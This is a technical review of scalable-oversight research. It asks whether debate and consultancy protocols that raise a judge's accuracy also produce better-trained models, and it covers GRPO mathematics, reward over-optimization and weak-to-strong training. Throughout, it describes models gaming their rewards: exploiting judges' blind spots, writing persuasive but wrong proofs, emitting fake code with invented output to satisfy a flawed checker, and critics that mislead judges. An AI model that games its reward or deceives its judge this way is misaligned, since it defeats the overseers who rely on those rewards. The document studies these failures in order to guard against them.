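# Does judging accuracy predict how well an oversight protocol trains a model?

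## Oversight protocols and how they are ranked by judging accuracy

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise an AI model on tasks where the model knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Developers already train language models partly on judgements of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model does the rating. Both methods depend on the rater's ability to tell a good output from a bad one. If raters cannot find the bugs in a model's programs, some buggy programs will earn high ratings, and training will make such programs more common.

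An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for reducing those errors by giving the rater help from AI outputs. It sets who speaks, in what order, and what the rater reads before deciding. The rater is called the *judge*, and their decision is the *verdict*. In most experiments the judge is a language model, usually weaker than the model under supervision, standing in for a human who finds the task too hard to judge alone. The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue against each other before the judge, on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying when an equally capable opponent can respond.

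Most experiments since then have ranked protocols by how often the judge reaches the right verdict. But much of the case for debate is about training, where the judge's verdicts become the reward for a stronger model. A protocol could produce accurate verdicts but train a model badly, or the reverse, and for several years almost nobody tested whether this happens.

### Four protocols

In **direct judging**, the judge works alone, either answering a question itself or marking a model's answer right or wrong. A plain RLAIF set-up has the judge mark answers unaided, so this second form is the natural baseline for more elaborate protocols.

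In **consultancy**, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Many experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer in half the runs and a wrong one in the other half, so that the judge learns nothing from which answer the consultant defends. In *open* consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is a harder baseline to beat, since a capable consultant will choose the correct answer more than half the time.

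**Debate with assigned sides** needs two candidate answers. Each debater defends one of them for a set number of rounds, then the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In **proposer–critic debate**, the proposer writes a single answer, the critic comments on it, and the judge decides whether it is right. It doesn't require a wrong alternative, so it suits tasks such as programming, where there is no natural list of possible answers. In some versions the critic may agree with the proposer, while in others it is told to attack the answer regardless.

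### Judging accuracy and training value

Write $c(x,a)=1$ if answer $a$ to task $x$ is truly right and $0$ if it is wrong, and $J_P(x,a)=1$ if the judge approves the answer under protocol $P$. Let $\pi_0$ be the model whose answers the experimenters collect, with no training on the verdicts. For a protocol over single answers, judging accuracy is

$$A(P)=\Pr_{a\sim\pi_0}\left[J_P(x,a)=c(x,a)\right].$$

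Now train the model on the verdicts and call the result $\pi_P$. The training value of the protocol is the true accuracy of that new model:

$$V(P)=\Pr_{a\sim\pi_P}\left[c(x,a)=1\right].$$

$V(P)$ depends on the judge only through the model that its verdicts train. $A(P)$ is an average over $\pi_0$'s answers, but training pushes the model towards answers that the judge approves, including those it approves by mistake. Suppose a judge correctly assesses 90% of $\pi_0$'s answers but always passes a certain kind of bogus proof. If $\pi_0$ almost never writes such proofs, the flaw barely lowers the judge's accuracy. But if the model writes one during training, the judge will reward it, and training will push the model to write more of them.

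Google DeepMind researchers Siegel, Jaques and Shah (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker, frozen judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post on the same experiments, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the judge's reward kept climbing in these runs while true accuracy rose, peaked early and then fell. With a critic, true accuracy peaked higher, closing 45% of the gap between training on the unaided judge and training on the answer key.

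In their post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response at deployment and discard the critic and the proposer's later turns. The rest of the debate exists to produce a reward, so it matters only through its effect on that first response. They accept that the critic may lie. A critic that overstates its case still counts as working correctly, provided the proposer's first answers are right. But someone using debate to check a particular answer relies on the transcript and the verdict, so for them a misleading critic is a defect.

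### Hidden stories

The experiment that made debate between language models look promising was a reading test. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By design, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could read the story and the judge could not.

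Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters spoke simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. A consultant got 300 words per speech, so that no protocol could win by showing the judge more text. A software tool compared every quotation with the story and labelled exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those. For the main results, both debaters and consultants used best-of-16 sampling, in which the model drafted each speech sixteen times and a second model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive draft.

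| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy, assigned answers | 54% | 78% |
| Debate, assigned sides | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one with the full text, and consultancy closed about an eighth. The human figures come from 21 judges, who gave 953 judgements in the test phase. Debate's advantage over consultancy held both when the judge only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when the judge could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048).

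The same study gives an early sign that a protocol's accuracy varies with the skill of the models arguing. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models, ran a tournament, and gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Training on verdicts would also select for persuasiveness, and much more strongly. So consultancy's 54% probably overstates its value as a source of reward, and one might hope that debate's 76% understates its value, though nobody had yet tested this by training a model.

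It is less clear how far the result applies beyond hidden texts. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story in which its answer was true, and the judge would be unable to tell.

### Nine tasks, most of them with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) took up this doubt in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They pointed to a comparison in Khan's data in which judges who saw only the verified quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments. If that is right, the gain on QuALITY came mostly from fetching evidence rather than from arguing.

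Their study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were *extractive*, meaning that the debaters had an article the judge could not see. Five were *closed*, meaning that the judge could see all the material: exam questions, graduate-level science, school mathematics, synthetic logic problems, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The remaining task included images. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The experimenters assigned the sides in debate. In consultancy, they had the consultant argue each question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

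Debate came out above consultancy on all nine tasks. Against direct judging the picture was mixed. On the extractive tasks debate beat a judge without the article, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, and no protocol matched letting the judge read the article. On the closed tasks the outcome depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate answering alone than after a debate.
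- GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, was less accurate after a debate than alone.

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the informative cases, since Gemma was too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Those cases show a small benefit or none. They also warn that consultancy is a weak baseline, and the arithmetic bears them out. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50% under this design, whatever the judge already knew about the subject, because the consultant is wrong half the time by construction. Beating consultancy with assigned answers can mean little more than that debate does the judge less harm. (When the models chose their own side, judges fell for wrong choices less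 often in debate than in consultancy.)

Some of the judge's wrong verdicts could have been corrected with information already in the transcript. Kenton's team read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, 12 of them on the logic problems. In 11 of those 12, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and often the losing debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

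Judges were again more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller than on QuALITY and hard to see on closed tasks. The paper describes its results as "weakly promising signs" for debate.

### Code and logic puzzles with a free critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate improves a weak judge's reward labels when the judge can see both the task and the whole answer. It uses proposer–critic debate, in which the critic is free to agree with the proposer. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. Neither protocol makes a model defend a position it would reject, which removes the handicap that made consultancy so easy to beat in the earlier work, where the models were also very different.

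The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In CodeContests+, hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The proposer wrote an answer, the critic recorded whether it agreed, two rounds of speeches followed, and the judge then marked the answer right or wrong. The same answer went through each protocol, so any difference in the verdicts came from what the judge read after the answer.

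Their measure is macro-F1, and it needs some explanation because it differs from accuracy in a way that affects the ranking. Take the answers that are truly right as one class. *Precision* is the share of the judge's approvals that are deserved; *recall* is the share of right answers that the judge approves. Their harmonic mean is the class's F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

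Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for approving right answers and one for rejecting wrong answers. A judge who approves everything scores poorly on it. If 60.8% of a proposer's answers are right, that judge has 60.8% accuracy, but its F1 is about 0.76 on right answers and zero on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378. This matters for consultancy, which tends to make judges agree with the proposer. If the proposer is usually right, a judge can get high plain accuracy just by agreeing.

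Elasky's team tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same company. The gains below are in macro-F1 points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
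| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Three pairs gained a lot. Two showed no detectable gain, though the study could have missed one of up to three to five points. The larger Qwen pair's gain of 14.0 points falls to 7.3 under a simpler judge prompt, and the study treats 7.3 as the more reliable estimate. In the three pairs that gained, the improvement came mainly from judges approving wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy. They rejected right answers about as often as they did under consultancy.

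Checking an answer was easier than finding one in all five pairs, so this alone can't explain why debate worked in only some of them. Models that solved 60 to 74% of tasks alone could classify answers with a score of 76 to 91%. Elasky and colleagues found that debate's success followed two narrower conditions.

To help the judge, the critic has to be better at classifying answers than the judge is when it sees the answer alone. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic's margin over the judge was slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair.

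The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky's team reviewed samples of correct verdicts and scored whether the judge had done any reasoning of its own. Judges in the three successful pairs had done so in 78 to 100% of cases under every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, when it tended to just summarise the critic's remarks. The smaller Qwen judge's rate also fell, from 61 to 67% without a critic to 25 to 53% with one.

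Swapping the judge supports the condition about the critic's margin. When the 122B model replaced the 35B judge in the larger Qwen pair, with all answers and speeches unchanged, judging accuracy under debate barely moved, from 0.833 to 0.837. Accuracy under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, which shrank debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. Adding a second independent consultant did not reliably help the judge, so extra text probably does not explain the critic's contribution.

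Five pairs is a small sample, as the authors say, and the two conditions failed together in the same two pairs, so the data don't show which one matters. The claim that successful judges verify is also in some tension with the finding that their scores are within 3 points of the critic's. A judge that checked the critic thoroughly ought to catch some of its mistakes and score higher. A judge that scores almost the same may be repeating the critic's opinion with some working added.

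Measured judging accuracy also depends on the answer key. In the same group's earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges approved wrong answers 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The group traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications, and a review by language models flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. These problems may not explain the whole increase, but a protocol's rank can depend on the quality of the benchmark.

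### The update with mathematics

In June 2026 the team rewrote its public summary and added competition mathematics. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report results for eight combinations of pair and domain, and count debate as helpful in five. The table gives macro-F1 for three of their formats. Its last column gives the change in plain accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points.

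| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 (not significant) |
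| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 (not significant) |

The accuracy column exists because Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected to macro-F1 in the comments. Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are balanced between yes and no, even if those verdicts are no better than chance. On a set where half the answers are right, a judge who approves at random half the time scores 0.50, while one who approves at random nine times in ten scores about 0.40. So if debate makes judges approve fewer answers without making them better at telling right from wrong, macro-F1 will still rise.

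Elasky and colleagues conceded that a random judge's macro-F1 depends on how often it approves answers, and they calculated how much of the gains this could explain. For the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same approval rates would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the fourteen observed. All five gains also remain when measured by Youden's J, which is zero for any random judge. The ranking therefore holds, but the size of the gains depends on the measure used. In mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 and 2.5 points of accuracy.

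Elasky's team describe the answer-alone condition as the closest match to an ordinary model judge in RLAIF. Consultancy scores below it in all three mathematics rows, and when the team read the transcripts, they found that consultants talk judges into false agreement. In mathematics, debate beats the answer alone by 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pair but trails it by 0.4 points for gpt-oss and 5.0 for the smaller Qwen pair. This comparison matters to a developer deciding whether to add a critic to an existing RLAIF set-up. Debate has a clear lead over the answer alone in four of the eight rows, or three if one discounts the smallest lead.

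The mathematics rows have another problem. In their preprint, Elasky and colleagues argued against tasks that grade only a final answer, because a critic can accept an unproved step when that answer is right. The update, however, grades final answers, after repairs to the labels of one of its three sources.

It also describes the judges' behavior more openly than the preprint does. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must reflect question difficulty, since critics tend to get the harder questions wrong. Even so, the authors now think the judge is probably just accepting the critic's verdict much of the time. This does little damage when the models are fixed and the critic is good. But such a judge looks less reliable as a source of reward, because the reward then depends on whatever the critic has learned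 to say.

Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is a "scaffolded grader" and that the exercise no longer tests adversarial debate. The authors accept that their protocol is not adversarial. The debaters in their experiments follow prompts and have received no reward for winning.

### No training on the verdicts

None of these three groups trained a model on the verdicts they measured. Khan's team made its debaters more persuasive by picking the best of several drafts or revising a draft after criticism, not by training them to win. Kenton and colleagues describe judging accuracy on fixed models as a proxy for the value of a training signal, and note that the theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged. Elasky and colleagues write that better labels do not guarantee better or more robust models, and they leave open whether the parts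 of a debate that add nothing to the verdict might still help in training.

None of the proposers in these studies had been rewarded or penalised by the judge before writing the answers it marked. The protocol that gained fourteen points of macro-F1 on programming problems might therefore train a better programmer, or it might train a model that has learned which bugs the critic and the judge both overlook. Measurements on fixed models cannot distinguish these outcomes.

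## How a judge's verdicts change the model being trained

A training algorithm compares the judge's ratings of several answers to the same question, then adjusts the model to write the better-rated ones more often. Judging accuracy weights all of the judge's errors equally, but some cancel out in this comparison, while others are rare at first and affect most of the model's answers after enough training.

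### One training step

A widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one iteration in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, $a_1,\dots,a_G$, to the same question $x$.
2. The judge scores each answer, which gives the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
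4. The algorithm changes the model's weights $\theta$ so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

In symbols,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\varepsilon},\qquad \Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the gradient is the direction to move the weights to make $a_i$ more likely. If four answers earn 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the mean is 0.5, so the algorithm reinforces the first two and discourages the last two, whether or not the judge was right about them.

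A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that Dr. GRPO's designers found the division biases training according to how hard a question is.

In a debate, the reward comes from the judge's reading of the whole exchange. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled their judge eight times on each transcript and used the share of votes for the proposer as its reward. Six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model played both roles and learned from both rewards. (Their training algorithm is proprietary, so it may differ from GRPO in its details.)

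### Errors that cancel

The algorithm subtracts the group mean, so the judge's overall generosity doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. A lenient judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A strict judge accepts 30 percentage points fewer of each.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 80% | 50% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 40% | 10% |
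| Judging accuracy | 78% | 54% |
| Mean reward | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Right answer's reward minus the mean | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Wrong answer's reward minus the mean | −0.36 | −0.36 |

Under an algorithm that only subtracts the mean reward, both judges change the model in the same direction and by the same amount on average, even though the strict judge's accuracy is barely above 50%. A third judge that accepted everything would have 90% accuracy but teach the model nothing, since every reward would equal the mean.

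What the two judges in the table share is the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. This is Youden's $J$, the measure that Elasky and colleagues used to check their debate results:

$$J=\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})-\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

Both judges have $J=0.4$, and the judge who accepts everything has $J=0$. Judging accuracy also depends on how many of the model's answers are right, which is why it fell when the judge became stricter with a mostly correct model.

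Rad and colleagues show that, when the judge's errors are random, the expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They derive an equation for $p$, the share of wrong answers, as training proceeds:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear, and a noisier judge only slows this down. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers replace the correct ones, and if it is zero, their share stays the same on average. To test this, Rad's team trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

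The cancellation is less complete in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, note that $J$ alone sets the strength of the signal only if the algorithm stops at subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. In the example, if each answer gets a single yes-or-no verdict, GRPO's updates under the strict judge would be about 14% smaller. (If the judge votes many times on each answer and the algorithm averages the votes, the difference disappears.)

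Wrongly accepting answers also does more damage than wrongly rejecting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad's programming model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. Random errors can lower the final result, not just delay it, when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

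### Errors that a model can exploit

All of this assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is right. A judge that always passes a certain kind of bogus proof, as in the earlier example, violates this assumption.

Whether a model learns to exploit such a flaw depends partly on the optimization pressure. A common way to limit this pressure is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$. Training then maximizes

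$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers is from the old one. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the model can change in pursuit of reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so $r(a)-\beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ must be the same for every answer. This gives

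$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Training multiplies each answer's initial share by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

Now take a second constructed example, with a model that gives three kinds of answer. Half are correct, 48% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but persuasive. Two judges rate them:

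| | Share at the start | Judge X accepts | Judge Y accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Plainly wrong | 48% | 10% | 30% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 2% | 100% | 30% |

Judge X has a judging accuracy of 90.7%, and judge Y has 70%. X also has the higher $J$ at the start, 0.81 against 0.40. Let the reward for an answer be its acceptance rate, and apply the formula at four levels of pressure:

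| $\beta$ | Model's accuracy, trained on X | Model's accuracy, trained on Y | Share of answers X accepts | $J$ of judge X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 54% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 69% | 83% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | 95% | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 14% | about 100% | 99% | −0.05 |

Under light pressure, the more accurate judge trains the better model. The two judges train equally good models at a $\beta$ of about 0.14, and under stronger pressure the less accurate judge trains the better one. At $\beta=0.01$, judge X accepts 99% of the model's answers, of which 86% are wrong.

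The column for $J$ explains the reversal. Training on X first removes the plainly wrong answers, which X is good at spotting. The wrong answers that remain are mostly persuasive ones, and X likes those slightly better than correct ones. Write $s$ for the share of correct answers. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{ds}{d(1/\beta)}=s(1-s)\,J,$$

with $J$ measured on the answers the model gives at that level of pressure. So accuracy rises for as long as $J$ is positive and peaks when $J$ reaches zero. For judge X this happens near $\beta=0.15$, with the model at 94.4%. Judge Y makes more mistakes, but it treats both kinds of wrong answer the same, so its $J$ stays at 0.40 throughout.

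Measuring judge X's accuracy again during training would give little warning. At $\beta=0.1$, more pressure already makes the model worse, but X still classifies 89% of the new model's answers correctly. A small change to the judge would also alter the outcome. If X accepted persuasive wrong answers 94% of the time instead of 100%, its initial accuracy would rise only from 90.7% to 90.8%, but correct answers would then earn the highest reward, and enough pressure would eliminate the others.

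Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this in a controlled experiment with real models. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an otherwise perfect answer checker to which they had added specific flaws. One flawed checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that a model that reached 85.6% accuracy with a clean checker levelled off at 64.3% with the first flaw and collapsed to 0.6% with the second. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum, but to get "python" into its answers, it learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output.

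Another of their comparisons used two checkers that accepted some wrong answers. The first accepted those within a set distance of the true value on either side. The second accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer errors at the start. Despite its higher accuracy, the second checker trained worse models, especially for OLMo3-7B, possibly because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

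### Over-optimizing a reward model

The rise and fall under judge X has a well-known precedent. In RLHF, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, then train the language model on its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

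The gold score first rose and later fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the initial model, these curves fitted the results for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\gamma'\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ describe the early gains, while $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ describe the losses from over-optimization. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$. Gao's team settled on this curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

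Gao and his co-authors also suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they had reached that error. They found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, measurements on fixed outputs would predict training results rather well. But the reward models they tested shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made similar mistakes. Two oversight protocols, such as consultancy and debate, may have the same error rate but make quite different mistakes.

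Aouad and colleagues recently extended this work by varying the number of labelled comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score achievable with a proxy grew only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they have not yet tested the relationship in training.

### How much the rewards vary

A judge can also rank answers perfectly and still train the model poorly if its rewards are too close together. The *reward variance* is the variance of $r(x,a)$ over the answers $a$ that the current model gives to a question $x$. It is low when the judge gives nearly the same reward to every answer the model is likely to write.

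Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance makes training slow. Let $\bar V$ be the initial model's reward variance, averaged over the training questions. The time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward on a question by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t=\Omega\!\left(\bar V^{-1/3}\right),$$

which means that $t$ is at least some constant times $\bar V^{-1/3}$. The bound applies to the judge's reward and to the true reward alike. The constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

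The theorem makes three assumptions. The model writes one token at a time, choosing each with a softmax (the standard function that turns a network's scores into probabilities). The training algorithm knows the exact gradient of the average reward, including any KL penalty. The algorithm follows that gradient in infinitely small steps. Language models meet the first assumption. Real training only approximates the other two, because it estimates the gradient from a sample of answers and takes finite steps.

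Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are right. One judge scores right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank every right answer above every wrong one. But the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first judge and 0.0001 for the second, so the lower bound on training time is about twelve times as large for the second.

A second theorem shows that, in extreme cases, a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it fast if it gives a clearly higher reward to one good answer. A third shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the model being trained. These two theorems require a stronger assumption, that every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. The second result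 doesn't apply to best-of-N, which keeps the top-scoring answer however small the margin, so no reward model can beat one that ranks every pair correctly.

These results concern the speed of training. A judge with high variance can still be untrustworthy, and one who confidently rewards wrong answers will quickly train a bad model. Razin and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, broadly agree with the theory, and they too saw the true reward fall in some longer runs.

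GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would solve the problem if rewards were perfectly steady, because 0.51 and 0.49 would end up as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1. But if the reward is the average of eight votes, as in the debate training described above, each score has a random error of about 0.18, much larger than a gap of 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this noise along with the gap. Razin et al. make a similar point about multiplying all rewards by a constant, which did not change their results in preliminary tests.

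When a judge gives each answer a single yes-or-no verdict, the model learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group gets the same verdict, because all the advantages are zero. If the judge accepts 99% of answers, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. A protocol can make the judge more accurate on average and still leave it approving every answer to the questions where the model has most to learn.

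### What the example leaves out

The example with judges X and Y assumes that training finds every kind of answer the judge rewards, but training can only reinforce answers the model writes. When 2% of answers are persuasive but wrong, a group of eight answers contains at least one about 15% of the time. If the share were one in 100,000, fewer than one group in 10,000 would contain one. In Egashira's experiments, rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to fade during training even though the checker rewarded them. The formula therefore overstates the danger from flaws that the model rarely encounters. It can also misdescribe heavy pressure in general. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real optimizer with a small $\beta$ may settle on a few high-reward outputs without reaching the predicted distribution.

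The example also treats a single question in isolation. A language model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit rewarded on one can spread to others. The imitation code in the "python" runs was such a habit, which the model applied across sums. This spread may make a flaw worse by carrying a bogus style of proof to questions where the model would never have tried it. It may also help, if the model learns a sound method on questions where the judge is reliable and then uses it on questions where the judge is not.

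Finally, the example keeps acceptance rates fixed, but in debate training they change as the critic learns, so rates measured with an untrained critic describe only the start of training. A critic that gets better at exposing persuasive wrong answers could push their acceptance rate below that of correct ones, and heavier pressure would then favour correct answers. But the critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, including a correct one. If it learns to talk the judge out of correct answers, $J$ could turn negative sooner than without a critic.

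## Training a stronger model on labels that debate improved

The simplest way to train a model on a judge's verdicts is to collect them all before training begins. The judge labels a pool of examples, and a stronger model learns to predict the labels. Two groups have added debate to this kind of training. One reported the accuracy of both the labels and the model trained on them, which allows a direct comparison of judging accuracy and training value.

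### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised the basic set-up at OpenAI, with a small model standing in for human supervisors:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the *supervisor*, on true labels, then have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy serves as the upper limit.

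Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

In one later experiment on SciQ, a set of school science questions, the supervisor scored 90.0%, the student 91.5% and the upper limit 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 1.5 points of the 3.4-point gap between the supervisor and the upper limit, a PGR of 44%. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

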